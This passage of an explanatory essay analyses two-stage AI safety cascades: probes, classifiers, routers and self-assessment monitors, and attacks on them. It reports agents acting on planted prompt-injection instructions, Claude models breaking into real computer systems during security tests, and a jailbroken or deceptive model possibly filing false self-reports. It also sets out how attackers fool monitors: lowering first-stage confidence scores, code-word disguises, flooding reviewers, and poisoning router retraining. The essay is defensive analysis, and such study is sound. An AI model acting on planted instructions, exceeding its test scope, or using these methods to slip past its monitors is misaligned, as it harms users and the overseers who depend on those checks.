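In some systems, the answering model is the first stage. For example, an AI agent may notice that a file it loaded contains instructions planted by an attacker. *False Floors* analyzed logged episodes from five models in which such instructions were present. Harm followed in 0.4% of episodes where the agent flagged the instructions and 63% of episodes where it did not. The flag therefore looks like an excellent signal for escalation, although the same automated judge labeled both the flags and the harm, which may have exaggerated the difference.

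The attacker in this test knew which model it faced but could not see the model's internals. For each model, it used half of the runs to choose the most successful of three to six published attack templates, and the researchers measured the effect on the other half. In matched comparisons, the share of episodes in which GPT-5.4 expressed recognition of the attack fell from 22.6% to 3.0%. A separate count based on a fixed word list confirmed the drop.

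The other four models' recognition rates did not fall. Three flagged nothing in either condition, and the fourth was already being tested with the template it flagged least. An attacker who had to use one template against all five models gained nothing, so hiding which model is running might help defend against this attack. However, some products tell users which model answered, as Claude does after a switch.

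Lowering the recognition rate did not always increase harm. The researchers combined the logged episodes to estimate what would happen if a fallback model took over whenever the agent raised no flag. Most models rarely flagged anything, so the fallback model handled 94% to 98% of tasks. An attacker who knew only the first model lowered the estimated harm by 4.9 to 10.6 points, because one possible fallback model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was vulnerable to the standard template but resisted the others. Without that model, the same attacker raised harm by 2.3 to 8.9 points. An attacker who knew both models raised it by 2.6 to 11.9 points, depending on how the researchers matched the episodes.

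These estimates assume that an agent raises its flag before it does anything harmful, but the logs do not record whether this happened. The estimates still show why a developer should measure the harm done by the whole system and not just how often the first stage detects an attack.

*False Floors* also examined four restrictions on agents' actions, such as blocking network access or asking the user to confirm. No attack succeeded in the 130 episodes run with each restriction. But only 10 were informative after being matched with comparable unrestricted episodes, so the true success rate could be as high as 31%. The logs also contain no sign that software enforced the restrictions, so the attacks may have failed because the agents recognized them.

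### Changing confidence without changing the answer

If a cascade escalates uncertain cases, an attacker can defeat it without changing any of the first stage's verdicts. Suppose the first stage escalates requests that score between 0.35 and 0.65, and a harmful request scores 0.40. The first stage wrongly leans toward "harmless", but the request gets a second check. If the attacker lowers the score to 0.30, the verdict is still "harmless", but the system now answers without the second check.

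In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) demonstrated this kind of attack on image classifiers. They made tiny changes to images that raised the classifier's confidence when it was wrong and lowered it when it was right. They shrank any change that altered the predicted label, so accuracy stayed the same. One version of the attack required full access to the classifier, while the other used different classifiers as stand-ins and needed only the target's predicted labels.

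In the strongest attack on EfficientNet, a widely used image classifier, about 20% of the most confident predictions were wrong. In the worst possible case, every wrong prediction would have higher confidence than every right one, so a user who kept only the most confident 22% of this classifier's predictions would get only errors. The attack worked against several ways of measuring confidence, including averaging the predictions of several networks and using SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain.

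Common defenses may not detect such an attack. A company that monitors accuracy would see no change, and the alterations are harder to spot because they are smaller than those needed to change a label. The attacker needs to know whether each prediction is right, which makes large attacks on image classifiers harder but does not hinder someone who knows that their own request is harmful.

### Flooding the second stage

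Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, studied attacks that cause false alarms in four guard models that check images and text together. The attacker has full access to the guard model but doesn't know what text will accompany the images. They make barely visible changes to harmless pictures and post them online. When other people use the pictures in ordinary requests, the guard model blocks those requests.

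The guard models almost never flagged the original pictures. When the researchers used the larger of two sizes of change, the models flagged 76% to 86% of the altered pictures paired with realistic requests that the attacker had not seen. In 77% to 81% of cases, the researchers could also make the models give a harmless picture a specific label of their choice, such as violent crime or sexual content. This could be serious for users if a company suspends accounts after repeated flags.

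Simple image processing helped only a little. In one test, compressing the images cut the attack's success rate from 78% to 71%, and smoothing them cut it to 61%.

These guard models block what they flag. In a cascade, the same pictures would go to the second stage, and the damage would depend on how many that stage can handle. If the second stage is a classifier, the company can pay for more computing, but if it is a team of reviewers, the company can't expand the team quickly.

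Suppose ten reviewers can each handle 180 cases a day, at two minutes per case. The first stage normally escalates 1,500 requests a day, 30 of them harmful, and the team can review all 1,500. An attack then adds 10,500 false alarms a day, which would take about 13,000 altered pictures if 80% of them worked. The team can now review only 1,800 of 12,000 cases, or 15%. If it picks cases at random, it will see four or five of the 30 harmful requests on average. The company also has to decide what to do with the 10,200 cases that nobody reviews.

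| Policy for unreviewed requests | Result |
|---|---|
| Answer them | About 25 harmful requests a day get an answer |
| Block them | About 1,250 harmless requests a day are blocked, not counting those in the attack |
| Hold them for review | The queue grows by 10,200 a day and reaches 40 days of work after a week |

To see every case, the reviewers would have to cut their time on each from two minutes to 18 seconds. The share of cases that are harmful requests would also fall from one in 50 to one in 400, so reviewers might start to expect false alarms.

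Reviewing the highest-scoring requests first would help only if the false alarms scored lower than the real ones. If the company instead raised the threshold to keep its escalation rate fixed, it would avoid a backlog, but high-scoring false alarms could push harmful requests below the threshold, where nobody checks them. Grouping copies of the same picture so that one review covers them all would work better, because the attacker would have to circulate many different pictures.

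Shafran and colleagues found that thresholds calibrated on chatbot conversations to send half of the questions to the strong model sent about 98% of exam and math questions there. A similar change in what users ask could overload a second stage even without an attacker.

### What guarantees against small changes cover

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, studied attacks on the rule that decides who handles each case. An untargeted attack sends a case to anyone but the best decision-maker. A targeted attack sends it to one chosen by the attacker, who may want to overload that expert or may share in the expert's fees. In both attacks, the altered input x′ has to stay close to the original x:

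‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ

where γ is a small maximum distance. The paper's defense, called SARD, trains the deferral rule on the worst case within that distance. For each possible decision-maker, training uses the altered input that causes the greatest loss. The researchers proved that the training loss is consistent, so minimizing it also minimizes the worst-case cost of sending cases to the wrong place. In their experiments, the attacks seriously degraded existing systems, while SARD remained robust.

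Two images separated by a small distance usually look the same, but distance is a much poorer guide to whether two texts mean the same thing. An attacker can translate a request, reword it completely or spread it over several messages while still asking for the same thing, and a guarantee that holds only for small changes doesn't cover any of these attacks. Even the nonsense text in the router experiments counted as a large change. Adding the word "not" is a small change, yet it can reverse the meaning of a request.

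Like the guarantees described earlier, the proof also assumes that the original inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but someone who wants a harmful answer chooses the whole request. Consistency guarantees only that training aims at the best available rule, so the system will still miss many altered requests if that rule does. Montreuil and colleagues defend only the deferral rule and leave the experts' errors to other defenses, but in a safety cascade, the same wording may cause errors in both stages.

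### Why average calibration doesn't protect against chosen inputs

Developers measure calibration on past traffic, but an attacker can change which requests get a given score. Suppose 100,000 of a million daily requests get a score of 0.0001, and 10 of those are harmful, so the score is perfectly calibrated. The score is below the escalation threshold of 1 in 7,500 used earlier, so the system answers all 100,000 requests without a second check.

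An attacker then finds a wording that gives harmful requests this score and sends 500 of them. The share of harmful requests at this score rises to 510 in 100,500, or about 0.5%, which is 50 times the stated risk. The true probability of harm for the attacker's requests is 100%, yet the expected calibration error across all traffic rises by only about 0.0005. Nobody would notice this change, because the lowest error in the training experiments described earlier was 0.03.

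Recalibrating after the attack doesn't fully solve the problem. If the developer corrects the score to 0.5%, all 100,500 requests exceed the threshold and need a second check. The attacker can then switch to a new wording, while the second stage keeps checking ordinary requests that resemble the old wording. A better solution is to retrain the first stage to tell the attacker's requests from the ordinary ones, but this requires examples of the attack, and the system never escalated any.

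Average miss rates are misleading for a similar reason. The two-stage system in the first worked example missed 14.5% of harmful requests. If each rewording of a request had an independent 14.5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeded would be

1 − 0.855ᵏ

An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 54% after five attempts and 90% after fifteen, assuming the attempts are independent. In practice, they aren't. Some requests may fail however often the attacker rewords them, but an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed sooner. Once a wording works, the attacker can reuse or share it.

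### Ways to make attacks harder

A developer needs a random sample of unescalated requests for training labels, and this sample can also reveal attacks that the first stage misses. Suppose the developer sends 1% of these requests to a second stage that catches 90% of harmful ones. In the worked example, this adds about 9,500 checks per million requests. A single harmful request has only a 0.9% chance of being caught. But if an attacker uses the same wording 500 times, the chance of catching at least one is about 99%, and the developer can then train the first stage on it. Random escalation is much better at stopping widespread misuse than at preventing one catastrophic answer. It works less well if the wording also fools the second stage.

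Using different detectors can help, but the evidence is mixed. Shi and colleagues found that pictures altered to fool one guard model fooled the others only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time, which they attribute to the models' different image-processing components. Text attacks on routers transferred much better. When Zhang and colleagues had four routers vote on each question, the attacks still succeeded at least 99% of the time. Those routers used different methods but were trained on the same kind of data, so different designs alone may not be enough.

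The rule for combining the detectors' outputs also affects which attacks are easier. If one flag is enough to escalate a request, an attacker who wants an answer has to fool every detector, but a saboteur can cause a flood of escalations by fooling just one. If every detector has to flag the request, the attacker has to fool only one and the saboteur has to fool them all.

Checking the answer as well as the request forces the attacker to hide the harm in both. Text that misleads a check on the request may not appear in the answer. In the router experiments, for example, most answers didn't mention the added text. A classifier that also reads the answer, like the one described by Cunningham and colleagues, could still detect the harm in such cases. But an attacker can ask for the answer in a disguised form. An agent can also do harm before it finishes replying, so its actions need checking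 before they take effect.

Limiting repeated attempts makes it harder to search for a wording that works. Shafran and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each user whose questions go to the strong model unusually often. A company that uses routing for safety could instead restrict accounts whose requests it often flags. An attacker can get around either limit by opening new accounts, even one per request, so the limits work best when accounts are hard to obtain. They also do little against attacks prepared elsewhere, like the text that moved 70% of questions on routers it had never been tried on. And if false alarms count toward the limit, people who unknowingly use altered pictures could lose access.

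Retraining on past decisions gives patient attackers another way to manipulate a router. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that someone who can send many queries and see where they are routed may be able to bias the router's later training. In a safety cascade, an attacker could flood reviewers with harmless requests that share an unusual feature. The reviewers would correctly label them harmless, and a first stage retrained on those labels might learn to associate that feature with harmless requests. The attacker could then add the feature to a harmful request.

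## Developers' own tests: layered classifiers and self-assessment

Most of these attack experiments targeted a router or a guard model by itself. A company that runs an AI service can test a whole cascade, because it can pay people to attack the system and run it on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues did both at Anthropic. They built Constitutional Classifiers++ to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, developing it in steps and testing each version.

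### Checking the answer against the request

The system grew out of Constitutional Classifiers, language models that Anthropic trained on synthetic examples of exchanges that a written "constitution" allows or forbids. The constitution allows help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most restricted class under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the original version, one classifier checked the request and another checked the answer without seeing the request. According to Anthropic, this cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but required 23.7% more computing.

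Attackers got around the separate checks by telling the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the request. Such disguises also make the model less capable. Two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between those two scores worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that do even less damage to the answers.

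Cunningham and colleagues replaced the request classifier with an "exchange classifier" and dropped the separate check on answers. It first checks the request alone. Then, as Claude writes, it checks each new batch of text together with the request and everything written so far. This used 50% more compute than the original pair, because a larger model now had to read the answers.

To compare the versions, the researchers offered bounties for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions, in this case eight. Language models graded each answer against a list of points that a harmful answer would contain, and an answer counted if it covered at least half as many points as one from an unprotected model. An attack that succeeded on at least six questions was a "high-risk vulnerability". Participants found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts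 on the original design and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. One of the two attacks on the exchange classifier also worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

### Escalating instead of refusing

In the next version, a smaller classifier first checked all traffic and escalated about 10% of it to an exchange classifier that the researchers had trained from a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

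The researchers set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming. They could do this only because flagged requests were no longer automatically refused. If they had been, the classifier would have refused one user request in ten. To refuse only one in 1,000 by itself, it would have needed a much higher threshold and would have missed many attacks. A weak classifier can therefore work in a cascade, as long as its mistakes are mostly false alarms.

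The small classifier still accounted for about 77% of the compute, because it was a third the size of the larger one and had to process all the traffic. If checking all traffic with the larger classifier takes 1 unit of compute, this cascade takes about 0.43 units, with 0.33 for the small classifier and 0.10 for the larger one. The obvious next step was a first stage that used almost no compute.

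### A probe that reads every token

The final version uses a linear probe as its first stage. At each token, the probe multiplies the answering model's activations by learned weights and adds up the results across all layers. For a model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

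Training such a probe is awkward because each example has only one label, harmful or harmless, while the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same innocent paragraph, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a risk of 50% on the shared paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted the tokens unequally:

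loss = Σₜ wₜ · (loss at token t), where wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

Here zₜ is the probe's log odds of harm, averaged over the latest 16 tokens so that one odd word can't trigger a flag. A passage with log odds of 3, or a risk of about 95%, counts roughly 400 times as much as one with log odds of −3. Training therefore concentrates on the passages that show the harm in a harmful exchange, and on the probe's worst false alarm in a harmless one. The worst false alarm matters most because a single flag is enough to stop an answer.

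The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts by people whose attempts were not in the training data. About 1.4% succeeded, which was better than the small classifier from the previous version and almost as good as the one based on Haiku 4.5. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which is a good reason to let it escalate requests but not refuse them. Because the attempts were recorded, no attacker could adapt to the probe.

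### Combining the two scores

When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to the classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The classifier doesn't decide by itself. The system combines the log odds from both:

final score = 0.55 × probe's log odds + 0.45 × classifier's log odds

The researchers kept the probe's score because the probe and the Haiku classifier make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the small classifier's scores did, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's stopped more attacks than using either score alone or averaging the scores of the small and Haiku classifiers. The gain is probably a little overstated, since the researchers chose the averaging weights in that experiment using the same attacks they tested on.

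Suppose the probe gives a harmless chemistry question a risk of 90% and the classifier gives it 2%. The combined risk is 37%, so with a cutoff of 50% the user gets an answer. But averaging can also let an attack through. Suppose the probe gives a disguised attack only 12%, which is still enough to escalate it, and the classifier gives it 90%. The combined risk is 47%, so the system answers a request that the classifier alone would have blocked. Lowering the probe's score therefore helps an attacker even when the request is still escalated to the classifier.

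### What the tests found

The table compares the four versions. Compute is relative to the original design.

| Version | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
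| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system needs only about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute. Switching to a newer, more efficient classifier gave roughly a threefold saving, and escalation accounts for most of the rest. If a probe that uses almost no compute escalates 5.5% of traffic, the compute figure falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold saving that the researchers measured between the last two versions. Anthropic puts the total at about 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

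Most of the drop in the refusal rate did not come from the probe or the cascade. The final system flagged 0.05% of traffic in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026, compared with a published rate of 0.38% for the original Constitutional Classifiers. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original design for their own comparison, its refusal rate was only 0.073%. Both intermediate versions also refused less than the final one. Anthropic describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the true false-alarm rate could be lower.

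The red-teaming lasted an estimated 1,736 hours. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. This is strong evidence that the system is hard to break, but weak evidence that it is harder to break than the previous version. If the final system were as vulnerable as the two-classifier cascade, participants would still have found no more than one high-risk vulnerability about 48% of the time. If it were as vulnerable as the original design, the chance would be about 12%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they are not, so the real uncertainty is larger.

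A bounty also measures only what its participants can do. Experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The table's count for that version doesn't include these jailbreaks.

### Starting from the topic or from the activations

OpenAI's biology monitor also has two tiers, but its first stage has a simpler task than Anthropic's, which looks for jailbreak attempts directly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first stage is a fast classifier that decides only whether content is related to biology. Related content then goes to a reasoning model that uses more compute and judges whether the content is dangerous.

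Topic is usually much easier to recognize than intent. A topic classifier escalates a question about growing a virus whether it comes from a student or a terrorist. This suits the very low thresholds that are appropriate when the potential harm is severe. With the figures used earlier, a request deserved a second check if its risk was above 1 in 7,500, and many ordinary questions about dangerous viruses could exceed that. However, escalating by topic gives the second stage many requests to check. If 3% of requests concerned biology, the reasoning model would have to check 30,000 in every million, nearly all of them harmless.

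An attacker who faces a topic classifier has to hide the subject of a request as well as its purpose. That is harder in plain language, but a code such as "food flavorings" can hide the subject. Topic classifiers also suit biology better than computer security, because programming makes up so much of these models' use that a filter for code would escalate a very large share of traffic.

Google DeepMind chose probes to detect misuse in cybersecurity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* found that probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones. A probe that averages over a whole conversation can miss a short harmful passage, because ten harmful lines among a hundred thousand harmless ones barely change the average. Letting the strongest signals decide the score helped, but the probes also needed varied training data to work on other unfamiliar inputs. Like Anthropic, Google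 DeepMind got the best results for the money by passing some cases on to a language model.

Anthropic has since applied the same design to computer security. According to the article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe reads Claude Opus 5's activations on every request and passes whatever it flags to a second model, which judges the request and the answer. If the second model agrees with the flag, an older Claude model takes over. The checks cover everything Opus 5 reads, including files, search results and material from connected tools. This removes an easy way to hide a request, but it also means a web page the user has never seen can trigger a switch to the older model. Someone could plant text for that purpose, much as Shi and colleagues planted altered pictures.

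The safeguards trigger more readily when the protected model could do more harm. Anthropic reports a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model is more skilled at computer security. Fable 5.1's safeguards are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's, but they raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic has found no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity" for Fable 5.1.

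### Asking the model to rate its own conversation

A probe or small classifier can detect only the kinds of harm it has learned. The answering model has much broader knowledge of the world and has already processed the conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses these advantages to detect misuse. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and what led to the assessment.

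This takes little computation because Claude can reuse the KV cache, the intermediate results that a language model stores for text it has already processed. Claude has to read only the new instruction and write a few tokens, while a separate safety model would have to read the whole conversation from the beginning. A longer account on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the extra computation at under 2% on real traffic. The user never sees the report, and it doesn't become part of the conversation.

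Anthropic trained Claude to write the reports in two stages, according to 凤凰网. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety policies and wrote example assessments. Anthropic trained Claude to imitate only these assessments, not the rest of each conversation, so that it would not also learn to produce the harmful content it was assessing. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning, scoring Claude's reports on six points: correct format, whether Claude flagged the right conversations, the category of harm, the subcategory, whether it correctly recorded a refusal, and how close its priority score was to the stronger model's.

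That last score ranks conversations for reviewers and is not a probability of harm. To use it in the threshold formula from the theory section, a developer would first have to check how often conversations at each priority level turn out to be harmful.

In tests on four sizes of model at a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of violations caught rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. The method also worked well on kinds of harm missing from its training data. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud, detection of the missing category hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed between 80% and 90% or higher. This is a much better result than SELF-GUARD had in 2024, when its tags missed whole topics that its training data lacked. However, Claude's earlier training data surely included a great deal about fraud, so a kind of misuse that nobody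 has written about would be a harder test.

### What 78% measures

Zhang and colleagues tested self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 by comparing it with a stronger prompted classifier, a general language model given written instructions instead of special training. At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of those it labeled high priority.

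These rates measure agreement with another classifier. True recall is the share of all harmful conversations that self-assessment flags, and it can't be calculated because nobody knows which conversations are harmful. If the stronger classifier catches 60% of harmful conversations and all of its flags are correct, self-assessment catches 78% of that 60%, or 47% of the total, plus an unknown part of the 40% that the stronger classifier missed. Its true recall could then be anywhere from 47% to 87%.

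The comparison can also understate how accurate self-assessment is. If the stronger classifier wrongly flags a harmless conversation and Claude doesn't, this counts as a miss by Claude, and if Claude catches something the classifier overlooked, it counts as a false positive. Other safeguards do seem to overlook things, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. However, Claude learned to make these reports from a stronger model working from Anthropic's policies. If the classifier in the test is that model or a close relative, Claude and the classifier will probably share blind spots, and their agreement will make both look more accurate than they are.

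The 78% also covers some conversations in which Claude refused, and a model that has just refused a request on safety grounds should have little trouble reporting it. For safety, the more useful number would be the share caught among harmful requests that Claude answered.

If harm were as rare as in the first worked example, self-assessment would flag about 780 harmful conversations and nearly 10,000 harmless ones in every million, far too many for people to read. Anthropic therefore groups the flags by organization every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to its safety team.

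Grouping flags by account makes harmful accounts much easier to spot. If false alarms were random, an ordinary account with 50 conversations a day would get three or more flags on about 1.4% of days. An account with ten harmful conversations among its 50 would get that many almost every day. In practice, false alarms cluster on people such as nurses and security researchers, who have borderline conversations all the time, so grouping makes them stand out along with the criminals. For authorized security testers, Anthropic can add a note to the assessment instruction saying which systems they may attack, so that Claude flags only work on other targets.

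Anthropic has used self-assessment since June 2026. In one case, it flagged more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, it led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. These cases are good evidence that self-assessment adds something to the other safeguards, but they don't show what share of violations it misses.

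### Could a manipulated model still report the problem?

One obvious objection to letting a model report on itself is that the same weights produce the answer and the report, as O'Shei (2026) points out in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*. If a clever prompt has convinced the model that helping is acceptable, the model may also conclude that there is nothing to report. A small moderation model understands less, but the attacker hasn't spent the conversation persuading it.

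The 78% figure could easily hide this problem. Suppose 950 of 1,000 harmful conversations are plain requests and 50 are successful jailbreaks. If self-assessment flags 81% of the plain requests and only 20% of the jailbreaks, it still flags 78% overall, but it misses 40 of the 50 conversations in which an attacker defeated the model's training.

Still, a model that agrees to help may have recognized the harm. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* found that leading models often answer questions that they classify as harmful when asked. In such cases, asking the model directly about safety would reveal a judgment it had not acted on. This is encouraging, but the finding concerns models that answered despite being able to identify the harm. A model that has accepted a false story, for example that the user works at a licensed laboratory, may repeat the story in its report.

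Anthropic's own tests suggest that the objection is a serious one when attackers can see the results. Using self-assessment to block answers in real time reduced the success rate of attacks only from 79% to 54%. That means it stopped about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, far below 78%. The explanation given is that a block shows the attacker which wording triggered it, so the attacker can keep rewording the request until it gets through.

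The company responded by removing that feedback. Self-assessment runs in the background, so an attacker gets the same answer whether or not Claude has flagged the conversation. Zhang and colleagues also present it as an addition to other safeguards, not a replacement. A prompt that produces a clean report still has to get past the probe and the separate classifiers, and a few bad reports in a day are enough to draw attention to an attacker whose reports are usually clean.

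This answers the objection for misuse that continues over many conversations. It does much less about a single dangerous answer, which the user already has by the time anyone reads the report. The secrecy is also incomplete, because users can infer from a suspended account that they were detected. A future model that deliberately deceived its users or developers could also lie in the report, as 凤凰网 also notes. O’Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that a model's arguments cannot override, which seems sensible.

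### Traffic that the safeguards never reached

Only the developer can measure how often a safeguard triggers on real traffic, what it costs to run, and how successive versions compare under the same attacks. Outsiders can contribute attack tests. The UK and US government AI institutes and the research group FAR.AI have all red-teamed versions of Constitutional Classifiers++. But all of these tests examine safeguards only while they are switched on.

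The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use stopped the biology classifiers from blocking any of 133 million exchanges with contractors. The setting also turned off logging, so flagged exchanges never reached a reviewer. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors involved. Even thorough red-teaming of the classifiers would not have revealed this problem, and a miss rate measured on protected traffic did not apply to these exchanges.

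Anthropic then searched the exchanges with its own cascade. Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that a person had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Sonnet 5 could still have missed misuse in the millions of exchanges it did not flag, and the most important people to find would have been those who knew how to disguise a request.

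A developer can also miss incidents by searching an incomplete set of records. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The company later found another set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident.

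The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and escalated 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. The search found all four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is a useful but limited check, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the company already knew what these four looked like when it designed the search.

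## Records from deployed systems: rerouted and flagged requests

Outsiders can see some of what happens when Anthropic's safeguards trigger, although they cannot search its transcripts. The public record for Claude Fable 5 is unusually detailed because Anthropic changed the model's safeguards several times in 2026 and explained why.

### A deliberately broad start

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

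Anthropic made the classifiers broad so it could release the model sooner. On earlier models, it had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It was no longer sure this was enough, because well-resourced groups might want help with risky research and the models had become better at real scientific work. Fable 5 therefore passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Anthropic's Dianne Penn called this approach "deliberately more conservative". The company expected to reroute fewer harmless requests over time.

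A fallback model makes it easier to justify flagging requests broadly. Suppose, as before, that a harm counts as a loss of 10,000 and refusing a harmless request counts as a loss of 20. A system with no second check should then refuse any request with a risk above about 1 in 500. If Opus 4.8 answers harmless users instead, a false alarm might count as a loss of only 2, and the system should reroute any request with a risk above about 1 in 5,000. This assumes that Opus 4.8 gives an attacker no dangerous help.

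The 5% figure is a share of sessions, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.05% of exchanges that Anthropic's classifiers refused in the earlier trial on Sonnet 4.5. If every session had 50 requests and each request had the same independent chance of triggering a switch, 5% of sessions would correspond to about one request in 1,000.

An average also gives little information about specialists. If 2% of sessions involved security work and all of them switched models, they would add only two percentage points to the overall rate. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told CSO that during his first tests Fable 5 had passed his routine work to Opus 4.8, including incident response and basic forensics, which are defensive tasks.

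### Limits that users could not see

Anthropic also restricted help with developing the most advanced ("frontier") language models, but at first it hid this restriction. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quoted the relevant passage from Fable 5's system card, which describes the model's safety tests. The safeguards would make Fable 5's answers less effective instead of switching to another model. They would do this by changing the prompt, shifting the model's internal activations or using a small set of extra trained weights.

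Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the limits would have weakened at least 30% of the answers they received.

Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models. Enforcing the ban through safeguards would avoid helping the people most willing to break it. Hiding the limits also denies attackers feedback. When Anthropic used self-assessment to block answers in real time, that kind of feedback made self-assessment less effective.

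However, hidden limits make it hard to evaluate a model. An outside evaluator who got a poor answer about training a language model could not tell whether Fable 5 lacked the ability or the safeguards had weakened the answer. The evaluator might then underestimate how much the model could speed up AI research. Researchers whose harmless work triggered the limits would not know there was a false alarm to report. Self-assessment is also secret, but it doesn't change the answer, so it causes neither problem.

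Many developers and researchers were angry. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, quotes policy analyst Dean W. Ball, who called degrading research help without telling the user "shockingly hostile". Willison reported that Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and began visibly sending these requests to Opus 4.8. He welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction. *The Batch* compared the restriction to Microsoft banning the use of Windows to build competing software.

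Evaluators can account for a fallback when it is visible. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains how the company did this in its own benchmarks of Fable 5.1. On some tests, tasks that triggered the safeguards scored zero, and on others an Opus model finished them. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive safeguards, scored 60.9%. The safeguards probably account for much of the gap, and if they had been hidden, Fable 5.1 would have looked like a weaker model.

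### One reported miss

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

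Anthropic accepted that the researchers had bypassed its safeguards but argued that this could do little harm. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

If the classifiers had flagged the request, it would have gone to Opus 4.8, which was able to find the same flaws, though its safeguards might have stopped it from doing so. When a developer uses a fallback model, the harm from missing a risky request is therefore only the extra help that the attacker gets from the main model. This help may be close to nothing for a routine vulnerability and very large for a complex attack on a power grid.

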